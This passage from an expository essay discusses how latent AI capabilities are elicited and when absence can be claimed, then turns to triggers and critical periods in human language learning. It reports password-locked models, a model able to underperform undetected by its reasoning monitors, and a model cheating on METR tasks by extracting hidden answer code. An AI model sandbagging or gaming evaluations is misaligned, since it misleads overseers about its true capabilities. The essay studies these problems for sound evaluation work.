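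That is useful but gives little warning, since a developer could make a jump of that size in a single new model. The researchers also tried APPS, a harder programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no Llama 2 model is that large.

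The formula also estimates how much exposure a given checkpoint needs. In the invented case, a model with a loss of 2.16 needs 500 examples, and one with a loss of 2.04 needs 50. The number falls smoothly as pretraining improves, and the formula has no point where teaching ends and elicitation begins. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing capability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway. Their smallest useful fine-tuning sets often had a few hundred examples, which is enough to teach something. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still calls the question unclear.

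The timing also depends partly on the random seed, as we saw with *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. That study tested models on single questions, and a benchmark with thousands of questions should average out some of the randomness. Still, a forecast from one pretraining run may not hold for another run of the same recipe.

Checkpoints can also make early pretraining look worse than it is. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models from complete runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion tokens. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tests and mathematics. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the checkpoints had not been through that stage. Part of the gain from fine-tuning an early checkpoint may therefore come from completing that stage.

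### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

Reinforcement learning depends more directly on pretraining, because the model must already produce some good answers. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model needed surprisingly little pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%.

At a success rate of 2%, training has some correct answers to learn from. If every problem were equally hard, a group of eight answers would contain at least one correct answer about 15% of the time. But on some early checkpoints, from between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, training improved the model with some random seeds but not others.

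*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave chess models limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints, and that a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after reinforcement learning. A general minimum amount of pretraining is hard to name because it probably depends on how often the model gets the particular task right by chance or partial skill.

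### When steering works before prompting, and after

A checkpoint can also have a capability before ordinary prompts bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training images.

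Each checkpoint was tested in three ways: with an ordinary prompt, with a prompt asking for a more intense blue than usual, and with a direct adjustment to the model's internal activity to add blue and small size. From about 6,000 training steps, the exaggerated prompt and the internal adjustment both produced small blue circles in all five runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs produced them almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others still failed.

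Asking for extra blue does not by itself supply the answer, because the same methods failed on earlier checkpoints. The models must have learned something by step 6,000 that the methods relied on. When the researchers took the part of a successful final model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier checkpoints, ordinary prompts worked from about the same point in training as the other methods. The later training seems mainly to have taught the model to connect the prompt with an ability it already had.

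For some combinations, that connection may never form. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts failed to produce women wearing hats even after 2 million training steps, although adjusting the model's internals could produce them from about 500,000 steps. At any point in those 2 million steps, an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't generate such images.

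Language models don't always follow this order. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, took checkpoints from a model called Crystal, gave each a little dialogue training, and tried to make its answers angrier by steering its internal activity. Steering had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it suddenly began to work, although the model could already express anger when prompted before then. Steering towards fear also worked fairly early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and had weak effects.

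She and colleagues suggest that this kind of steering works only when a concept has a distinct direction in the model's activity, and that this direction takes longer to develop than the ability to express the concept. The tasks may also explain the difference from the image models. Angry writing is common in pretraining text, so a language model gets plenty of practice responding to requests for it. The image models had never been given a prompt for a small blue circle. Either way, a failed attempt at steering is poor evidence that a checkpoint lacks a capability.

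### What pretraining has to contain

The image models had learned "small" from red circles and "blue" from large ones, and could combine the two without having seen a small blue circle. This may be the most favourable case for a small exposure, because the model has already learned all the parts and only has to put them together or link them to the prompt.

The parts also need to appear separately. Park and colleagues trained other models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, but removed the word "red" from some of the triangles' descriptions. The more often they removed it, the more the models treated redness as part of being a triangle. When they removed it every time, a request for a blue triangle produced a red one. When they removed it from half of the descriptions, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked from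 about step 1,000.

Individual facts also need to appear in varied wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li described an extreme case in 2023, in which models had stored facts that fine-tuning could not extract because pretraining had given each fact in only one wording. Such facts are in the parameters, but they don't meet our definition of a latent capability because a little fine-tuning doesn't bring them out. The number of times a fact occurs in the training text is therefore not enough to predict how easily a model will recall it.

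Even having the test material in the pretraining text may not help. *Amuro and Char* (2024) tested checkpoints from throughout a model's pretraining, with four examples in the prompt. Scores never improved on two tests that had probably leaked into the training text, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on summarising news.

Reinforcement learning seems to help most when the model already has partial knowledge from pretraining. In the artificial reasoning tasks of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, the largest improvement came when a limited share of the pretraining problems were fairly hard, such as 20% with seven to ten operations. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It added only a little when pretraining had already covered the harder problems well.

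### Traces in filtered text

If a little earlier exposure makes such a difference, a little text that slips through a filter can spoil an experiment. Levine and colleagues tried to remove everything written after 1930, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through wrong dates in library records or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Newer AI transcription tools also sometimes add modern facts to the text they transcribe.

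Researchers can look for traces of a capability before they give a model any examples. Zeng and colleagues measured how well their pretrained models predicted arithmetic, and the one trained on filtered text did far worse, as expected. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a set of 2,344 historical events to test their model's knowledge of history and check for information from after its cut-off. These checks can find a large leak, but a model could pass a history test even if its training data included a few pages of computer code.

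Traces of a capability in the pretraining text make it look as though a model has learned something new from very few examples, when the examples have only brought out what it had already read. The effect could be large. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model learned latent medical codes about four times as fast as the other codes, a bigger saving in training than Zeng and colleagues found from language pretraining as a whole. A researcher who believed the text contained no traces would attribute the whole saving to the model's ability to generalise.

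Filtering too much causes the opposite mistake, because a model that needs many examples afterwards may be missing related skills as well as the one under study. Zeng and colleagues' filter discarded more than half of the documents, probably including much of the scientific and technical writing, since it often contains digits and symbols. They trained their comparison model on the same amount of unfiltered text, which controls for the quantity of text but not its subject matter.

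A good way to measure the effect of traces would be to add ten, a hundred or a thousand passages about the missing subject to otherwise identical pretraining sets, then plot an exposure curve for each model. This would be very expensive for a model the size of talkie, but each of Zeng and colleagues' pretraining runs took only about 48 hours on two GPUs.

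## If no exposure brings a capability out, is it absent?

A model may have a capability even if an experiment fails to bring it out. If a model still translates badly after training on four examples, a fifth example, a different learning rate or a better prompt might bring the skill out. Good translation after the same training would show that four examples were enough, but not whether the model already had the skill or learned it from them.

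Failure to bring out a capability is good evidence that a model lacks it only if the method would probably have worked on a model that had it. Similarly, someone looking for a lost key can be fairly sure it isn't in the house after emptying every cupboard, but not after checking one drawer.

A claim of absence also needs to state the limit on exposure, such as "no improvement with up to 512 examples," so that others can check and use it. Increasing the exposure until something works would not settle the question either, because enough data can teach a model many things it never knew. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes the related argument that if a capability claim omits the elicitation method, it is a claim about only one testing configuration.

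### How a failed attempt can mislead

Poor demonstrations can keep a model below its best performance, however many are used, as happened with the password-locked models. Good demonstrations can also fail if the model works best in a different way from the person demonstrating. In an example from Redwood Research, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A model trained to copy the humans might do worse than one using its own methods. And if a model is better than any available expert, nobody can write demonstrations that match its skill.

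Reinforcement learning needs at least one good answer to reward. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100,000 attempts. If researchers grade 32,000 attempts, as in the expert-iteration experiments on locked models, they have a 73% chance of seeing no correct answer. Training would then fail just as it would if the model could never solve the problem.

Researchers may also stop the series of exposures too early. Recovering most of the hidden performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, so researchers who stopped at 16 could easily have concluded that little performance was hidden.

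Missing tools are another cause. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model doesn't show how much more it could do with tools, or as part of a larger system that lets it plan and act over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests on a model released in September 2026, shows how much the set-up may matter. The security company Irregular tested the model without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own staff gave it web access, source code and up to 64 helper agents, and let it run for much longer than a typical test. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. Neither company names Irregular's targets, so they may have been harder. Still, someone who saw only Irregular's result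 might have concluded that the model couldn't attack hardened software.

Sometimes the test is at fault. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model was not told this. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random should be right about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably has more to do with how the model approached the task, or how the test scored it, than with its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI is retiring the test, mainly because some earlier versions of the model worked out from the name of a software setting that there was only one right answer.

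Finally, a model may deliberately underperform on tests. Elicitation by training assumes that training will correct this. If a model performs worse in tests than it would in use, and the training doesn't remove that difference, its scores will understate what it can do.

### Testing the method on a known capability

Evaluators can check their procedure by planting capabilities in copies of a model, for example with a password lock, and counting how many the procedure detects. If it misses them, its failure to find a capability in the original model is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Laboratories that test blood for a virus use positive controls in the same way, running the test on samples known to contain the virus.

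Suppose, as an invented example, that it finds 90% of planted capabilities. Before testing a new model, the evaluators think there is a 30% chance that it has a particular latent capability. The procedure then finds nothing. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The model has the capability and the procedure missed it: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03.
- The model doesn't have the capability: 0.70.

The probability that the capability is present therefore falls from 30% to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%. This final probability can be much higher if the procedure is less reliable or the capability was more likely to begin with.

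| Share of latent capabilities the procedure finds | Chance of presence after a failure, starting from 30% | Chance of presence after a failure, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 90% | 4% | 19% |
| 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 20% | 26% | 65% |

The calculation assumes that the procedure never seems to find a capability the model lacks. If training taught the missing skill in a fifth of such cases, a failure would leave a 5% chance that the model has the capability, instead of 4%. This error matters little here, and far less than whether the 90% figure is right.

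A small number of controls can't establish the detection rate precisely. If the evaluators planted ten capabilities and found nine, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. At 56%, failing to find a capability would still leave a 16% chance that it is there.

The larger problem is that planted capabilities may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because a password-locked model was recently trained on the hidden skill. Researchers can also plant only capabilities they already know how to produce and measure. If experiments found natural latent capabilities only half the time, the 4% in the example would rise to 18%.

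The choice of control matters too. Le and colleagues' fine-tuning worked on password-locked models but largely failed on a circuit-broken one, so an evaluator who used only the locked models as controls would trust the method far too much.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns of the same problem in unsupervised elicitation, where researchers try to get correct answers from a model without having correct answers to train it on. It argues that testing such methods only on standard benchmarks like GSM8K would probably make them look better than they are. Where nobody can check the answers, a method's failure might then go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. The paper recommends testing the methods on datasets that contain the difficulties of real use. For positive controls, this would mean hiding capabilities in several ways,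 including some that the procedure's designers have never seen.

Repeating a method adds less evidence than it may seem to. If two procedures each find 90% of latent capabilities and fail independently, then a failure of both would reduce the probability that the capability is present from 30% to about 0.4%. But two kinds of fine-tuning that use the same poor demonstrations will tend to fail together, so the second failure would add almost no evidence.

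### When elicitation sets an upper limit

Developers usually want more than a probability that a capability is present. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on how dangerous a model's performance could be in a particular setting. It then considers what evidence a developer would need to justify that limit through elicitation, which depends on the elicitation method.

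One method is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version the developer has trained to follow requests without the usual refusals. This is convenient because the developer can use the same version for many tests. To rely on this method, the developer has to list the ways the model might underperform, show that helpful-only training removes most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely.

Helpful-only training works best on problems that show up in many tasks. A general reluctance to help with dangerous requests should appear whenever the training includes a few such requests, so the training can remove it. A problem confined to the one test the developer cares about might never appear in training, in which case the training wouldn't remove it. The developer then needs a separate reason to think the model has no such problem, such as scores that fit the trend from earlier models and fall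 as the questions get harder.

The other method is to fine-tune the model on the particular capability. The developer then doesn't need to argue that underperformance is unlikely, but has to defend three other claims. The first is that whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training tasks. The second is that the training penalises underperformance, which requires demonstrations or grading good enough to distinguish the model's best work from something worse. The third is that the training succeeds in removing the underperformance.

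Redwood Research illustrates the first requirement with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If a model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, fine-tuning on the five training tasks may not help. Something similar happened in the auditing game, when the blue team didn't train Oak on the security puzzles. Making the training tasks more like the test tasks would reduce this risk, but the model might then learn the capability from the training.

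Even with suitable tasks and good grading, training on a few demonstrations may not bring out a capability. A model can also underperform on one important task in a thousand without anyone noticing, because correcting the failure hardly changes the average training loss.

Fine-tuning seems to give the stronger argument that a capability is absent when good demonstrations or reliable grading are available. Prompting relies more on the claim that the remaining kinds of underperformance are unlikely. Redwood Research made that claim about the models of its time, which it thought could barely reason about underperforming on purpose and probably couldn't do so reliably. The claim is harder to make for Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being detected by the systems that monitor its reasoning. A developer therefore can't rule out deliberate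 underperformance by assuming that Astra is incapable of it, though the finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and favours stress tests like those with password-locked models. It lists three limits of these tests. Researchers built all the test models to underperform, so models that underperform naturally may work differently. A capable model might also underperform in the stress test itself. Finally, the tests can only show that a method recovers performance up to a level researchers can already observe. Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples would largely address the first limit, but more examples wouldn't remove the third.

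An upper limit also applies only to the conditions under which the developer tested the model. Better prompting or fine-tuning methods can make the same model more capable a year later. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests and respond to the results. Once the parameters are public, the tests would have to cover everything outside researchers might discover, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible.

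### What OpenAI did before declaring a capability absent

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Developers still have to decide whether a model has crossed the thresholds in their safety policies, and they publish some of the evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached its "High" level in AI self-improvement or its "Critical" level in biology, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and adjusted some scores for refusals.

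Adjusting for refusals can reverse a comparison with experts. On 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored about 86%, with 38 correct answers out of the remaining 44.

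These questions belong to the lower "High" level, which OpenAI treats Astra as having reached. For three of the Critical-level tests, OpenAI reports scores for both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version.

| Test | Ordinary model | Helpful-only model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
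| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on the other, so refusals can't explain why the model fell short. In a fourth test, Astra received 5,000 labelled examples of altered virus shells and had to predict how well other altered shells would package. It scored 0.528, closer to the threshold of 0.600. With so many examples, this was a fairly generous test, at least of what the model can learn from data supplied with the task.

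The thresholds are less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For the three tests in the table, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it also used a statistical baseline for the third test.

OpenAI rightly describes all its capability results as "a lower bound" and accepts that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. But a lower bound below a threshold can't show that the model's real capability is also below it. Concluding that it is below the threshold also requires judging that better elicitation would not close the gap. OpenAI's capability assessment reports no fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks themselves and no positive control to show how often its methods find a latent capability. It also doesn't report how many prompts and scaffolds the researchers tried.

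The evidence on self-improvement is harder to assess. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78%). OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High capability but does not give the threshold. With 41 bugs, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the result would be clearly below a threshold of 95% but not clearly below one of 80%.

### Other grounds for a claim of absence

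Anthropic reported in 2026 that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5, tested on influence campaigns, remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation. This failure under prompting is much better evidence that the capability is absent than a refusal from the finished model would have been.

Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a large investigation for a weaker model, as long as the tests bring out both models' abilities equally well and the judgment about the stronger model is sound.

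That judgment can be close. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 well below its human engineers in AI research, and METR's tests were consistent with this. Anthropic also decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Tests that are too easy cause a different problem, because a model that passes them all might be just above their level or far beyond it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. People who use a model every day may well have tried more approaches than a formal test covers. But 16 employees of the developer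 are a small group, and they can't report a capability that none of them has brought out.

Some evaluators also look for signs that a model held back. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check in which another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes or low effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a similar AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. Such checks take little effort and are worth doing. But OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, which suggests that a clean result now deserves less weight than it did for GPT-5.

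### What outside evaluators can check

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that evaluators can still judge a model's capability when their main test fails. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

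When METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. A model that cheats may or may not be able to do the task honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can hide a capability, just as a refusal can.

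METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR didn't infer it from failing to elicit the capability. This reasoning would also be least reliable for a model that broke the trend, which is the case evaluators would most want to catch.

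Readers can't check all of this evidence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

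This dependence on developers is common. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists the organisation's model evaluations. Of the 15 entries, 12 are partnerships with the developer, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models. After a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to the assessor and to the public. A useful minimum disclosure for a claim that a capability is absent would be the threshold, the exposures tried, the best score at each, and the share of known latent capabilities that the same procedure found.

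## What do triggers and critical periods mean in human language acquisition?

Linguists study triggers, the input that leads a child to choose among available grammars, to find out how much of a grammar children have to learn. Debates about critical periods concern when people can learn it. In a critical period effect, the later in life people first encounter a language, the less well they learn it, or the less easily they lose their first language.

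### Setting the word order

Noam Chomsky and the linguists who followed him proposed that children are born with principles common to all languages, known as universal grammar. These principles leave open a limited number of choices, called parameters. Ambridge (2024), in *Language Acquisition*, compares parameters to innate switches that children set by listening to the language around them. One switch might determine whether the object comes before or after the verb, and another might do the same for the subject.

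Even a limited set of grammars can be too large to search. Gibson and Wexler (1994), in *Triggers*, point out that 40 parameters with two possible values each allow 2⁴⁰ grammars, or about a trillion. Linguists had therefore assumed that learners can identify the right value of a parameter directly from certain sentences. Gibson and Wexler define a trigger as a sentence that is grammatical if and only if a particular parameter has a particular value. This holds for a *global* trigger whatever the values of the other parameters, but for a *local* trigger only when the others have certain values.

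They then describe a simple learner, the triggering learning algorithm (TLA). If its current grammar allows the sentence it has just heard, it changes nothing. If not, it picks one parameter at random, switches it, and keeps the change only if the new grammar allows the sentence. The TLA needs no memory of earlier sentences (*The TLA does not store sets of sentences*, blog post, 2020), although the linguist David Lightfoot has described it as checking whole grammars against whole sets of sentences.

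With two switches there are four possible grammars. In the table, S stands for subject, V for verb and O for object.

| Subject | Object | Sentences the grammar allows |
|---|---|---|
| After the verb | After the verb | VS, VOS |
| After the verb | Before the verb | VS, OVS |
| Before the verb | After the verb | SV, SVO (as in English) |
| Before the verb | Before the verb | SV, SOV |

Suppose a child in an English-speaking home starts with the worst guess, OVS. The child hears "Mary sleeps", an SV sentence, which this grammar doesn't allow. The child would reject switching the position of the object, because the sentence would still be ungrammatical. Moving the subject before the verb makes it grammatical and gives the child an SOV grammar. Later the child hears "Mary eats apples". Only moving the object after the verb makes this sentence grammatical, and that change gives the child English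 word order.

Two sentences can therefore be enough, if the child tries the right switch each time. If half the sentences the child hears are SV and half are SVO, each of the two changes has a one-in-four chance of happening with each sentence, so both together take eight sentences on average. The order of the sentences also matters, because a child who still has the OVS grammar can't learn from "Mary eats apples", which no single switch would make grammatical.

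### When there is no trigger

German and Dutch complicate this example. In main clauses, they put the verb second, so the German for "Hans buys the book" has the same order as English. In subordinate clauses, the verb goes to the end, as in "that Hans the book buys". Linguists usually treat this verb-final order as the basic one. A child who hears only "Hans buys the book" can't tell whether the language is like English or like German.

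When Gibson and Wexler added a third switch for this verb-second rule, none of the switches had a global trigger any more. Some of the eight grammars also became traps. A learner who reached one of them while learning certain other languages would never hear a sentence that led to the right grammar. The learner could avoid the traps by starting with the verb-second switch off, or by leaving it alone until the others were set. Gibson and Wexler favoured a solution of this kind, but they could not rule out that children learn in some other way.

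*On the Use of Triggers in Parameter Setting*, a 1996 follow-up by Frank and Kapur, shows that slight changes in the linguistic analysis can determine whether triggers exist. In *Do any of our Models of Parameter-Setting Work?*, Wexler (2015) reports that a later, more realistic system with 13 parameters made the problem worse, and concludes that nobody has shown that any model of parameter setting works.

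Lightfoot proposed in 1989 that children need only simple clauses, with no other clause inside them, and he answered his critics two years later in *Simple triggers and creoles*. Wexler objects that some facts never show up in simple clauses. In Danish, for instance, the verb's position relative to "not" shows one grammatical setting in subordinate clauses but not in main clauses. Lightfoot also suggested a cue for the verb-second rule: a sentence that begins with something other than the subject, followed immediately by the verb. But Korean and Japanese speakers often leave out the subject and say only the object and the verb, so a child who relied on this cue would wrongly conclude that Korean is a verb-second language.

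Children seem to get word order right early. Wexler cites recordings of 47 Dutch children aged between 19 months and just over three years. They put 953 verbs with tense in first or second position and only 11 at the end, while they put 606 verbs without tense at the end and only 20 near the start. This is strong evidence that the children knew the rule, but much weaker evidence that they learned it from a few sentences, because even the youngest had been listening to Dutch for a year and a half.

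### Learning from a lot of input

Other researchers think children build up their grammar gradually. On this view, which Ambridge calls constructivist, a child first learns whole phrases, such as "I'm kicking it" and "I'm eating it". The child then forms a pattern with a gap, "I'm [action]ing it", from these phrases, and only later arrives at a general pattern of subject, verb and object. How often the child hears each form matters a great deal.

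Children's mistakes fit this account quite well. Speakers of Serbian and Croatian can change the order of subject and object because word endings show which is which. Young children often ignore the endings and assume the most common order. Constructivists explain this by frequency, since nearly every relevant sentence has a word-order cue and far fewer have a useful ending.

Experiments with invented verbs test the two views more directly, because a child can't have memorised a phrase with a verb that didn't exist before. Children generally can't produce a sentence like "Big Bird is meeking Cookie Monster" until about their third birthday, unless they can put the new verb into a familiar pattern. Yet some children under two look at the correct picture when they hear such a sentence. Ambridge concludes that a good theory must explain both early knowledge and reliance on stored phrases.

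The choice of test affects when children appear to learn word order. They understand it before they use it in speech, so a researcher who tested only speech would conclude that they learn it at least a year later than they do.

Constructivists have pointed out that, in the word-order example, Gibson and Wexler assume the child can already tell which word is the subject and which is the object. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) argue that innate word-order parameters would be useful in principle, but that each proposed piece of innate knowledge has at least one of three problems. The child may have no way to connect it to the words they hear, it may not fit enough languages, or the learning needed to use it may make it redundant. If they are right, the child must hear much more language before the few sentences in the example can set the parameter.

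### Learning a first language late

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) separates three effects that people often treat as one: those on learning a first language, learning a second one, and losing the first.

Almost all hearing children are exposed to a language from birth, so most of the evidence on late first languages comes from deaf people. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and some first encounter a sign language at school or later. In 1990, Elissa Newport reported tests of 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Some had learned it from birth, some from the age of four to six, and some only after twelve. All three groups did well on basic word order, the feature that two sentences can set in the theory. But the later people had started,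 the worse they did on the more complex structure within signs.

Rachel Mayberry's 1993 study separated the effect of learning a language late from the effect of having no earlier language. Of her 36 deaf participants, 27 were born deaf and had learned American Sign Language as their first language, at ages from infancy to late childhood. The other nine had grown up hearing and speaking English, lost their hearing in late childhood, and then learned to sign. These nine recalled long, complex signed sentences better than people who had started signing at the same age without an earlier language.

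Mayberry and Kluender (2017) argue from such evidence in *Rethinking the critical period* that age affects first and second languages in largely different ways. In *Rethinking the critical period for language*, their reply to commentators, they add that a child's ability to develop a grammar at all declines sharply the longer the child grows up without language. The samples are small, and a child without language also misses much schooling and conversation. But age alone can't easily explain the difference in Mayberry's comparison, since both groups started to sign equally late.

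### Learning a second language

In 1989, Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport published the best-known study of second languages. They asked 46 native speakers of Chinese or Korean who had moved to the United States between the ages of 3 and 39 to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. Among those who arrived before puberty, scores fell steadily with age of arrival. Later arrivals had low scores that varied a lot but didn't depend on age of arrival.

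Final scores can't show when the ability to learn declines, though. Suppose it stays high until 17 and then drops. Someone who starts at 5 has twelve years before the drop, and someone who starts at 14 has three. The later starter may end up less proficient even though both learned equally fast at 14.

Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, gave an online grammar test to 669,498 native and non-native speakers of English. The large sample let them fit a model that separates the effects of current age, age at first exposure and years of experience. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays almost unchanged until age 17.4 and then declines.

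Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that a single cut-off for everyone was an artefact. When they analysed each type of learner separately, a model without a sudden break fitted better for people who spoke only English, had been bilingual from the start, or had moved into an English-speaking environment early. A break improved the fit only for people who had moved later or had learned English without living among its speakers. Since these groups differ in schooling and daily use of English as well as in age, the cut-off age of 17.4 shouldn't be treated as a fact about the human brain.

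Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, had already criticised the statistics in this field. A critical period predicts a bend in the graph of results against age. A strong correlation between the two can't show that bend, because a steady lifelong decline would also produce a strong correlation. When he tested for bends in two datasets from an earlier study, he did not find the predicted pattern consistently across languages.

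How many late learners count as fluent depends partly on which native speakers they are compared with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* gives results from two groups of native English speakers on a test of matching sentences to pictures. The normal range was 83 to 100 in a group averaging 13.7 years of education, and 89 to 100 in a group averaging 15.9 years. A late learner who scored 85 would fall within the first range but below the second.

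Even so, people who start a second language later tend to end up less proficient. Researchers disagree mainly about the shape and cause of the decline.

### Losing a first language

Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language completely, but children can. In *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) tested eight adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French-speaking families between the ages of three and eight. All were fluent in French and had no conscious memory of Korean. They did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to it. Brain scans taken while they listened to Korean sentences also showed no sign of remaining knowledge.

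Some of them had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. A child who keeps speaking a language until that age normally has a large vocabulary and most of the grammar, so they must once have spoken Korean well. Eight people is a small sample, but if that knowledge can become undetectable, a first language is much less secure in childhood than in adulthood.

### Maturation or entrenchment

One explanation is that these effects come from the way the brain matures. Some linguists think that universal grammar becomes partly unavailable with age. Others attribute the effects to general changes in the brain, such as synaptic pruning, which removes little-used connections between nerve cells and peaks in late childhood and adolescence. In both versions, plasticity (how readily the brain changes in response to new input) would decline even in someone who had learned very little.

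The rival account, called entrenchment, is that learning itself reduces plasticity. Early work on artificial neural networks suggests how this could happen. In many of these networks, each unit has an activation *a* between 0 and 1, and the size of a correction is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). Before training, activations tend to be near 0.5, which makes this product about 0.25. After long training, many are near 0 or 1. At 0.99 the product is about 0.01, so the same error produces a correction only one twenty-fifth as large. A network that has learned its first language well would then be slow to correct errors in a second.

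Pallier (2017) describes a related possibility, that actively using a first language prevents people from learning a second one perfectly. The brain circuits involved would stay plastic and could adapt again if the first language fell out of use. Hernandez, Bodet and colleagues also try to explain the late cut-off in the online data without a fixed biological deadline, using models in which brain and behaviour reorganise each other. Social explanations are also possible, since adults may be less willing to experiment, less eager to fit in, or less often surrounded by native speakers.

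Late first languages are the hardest case for the entrenchment account to explain. Mayberry found that people who grew up without a language did worse than people who already had one. The simplest form of the account predicts the opposite, because it holds that knowing one language makes the next one difficult. A defender could reply that the brain areas involved had taken on other functions in the meantime.

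The evidence is less decisive for second languages. Older learners have had more practice in their first language, so brain age and entrenchment nearly always increase together. Adoptees who seem to have lost their first language offer a way to separate the two, but only if they have really lost it.

### Relearning a forgotten language

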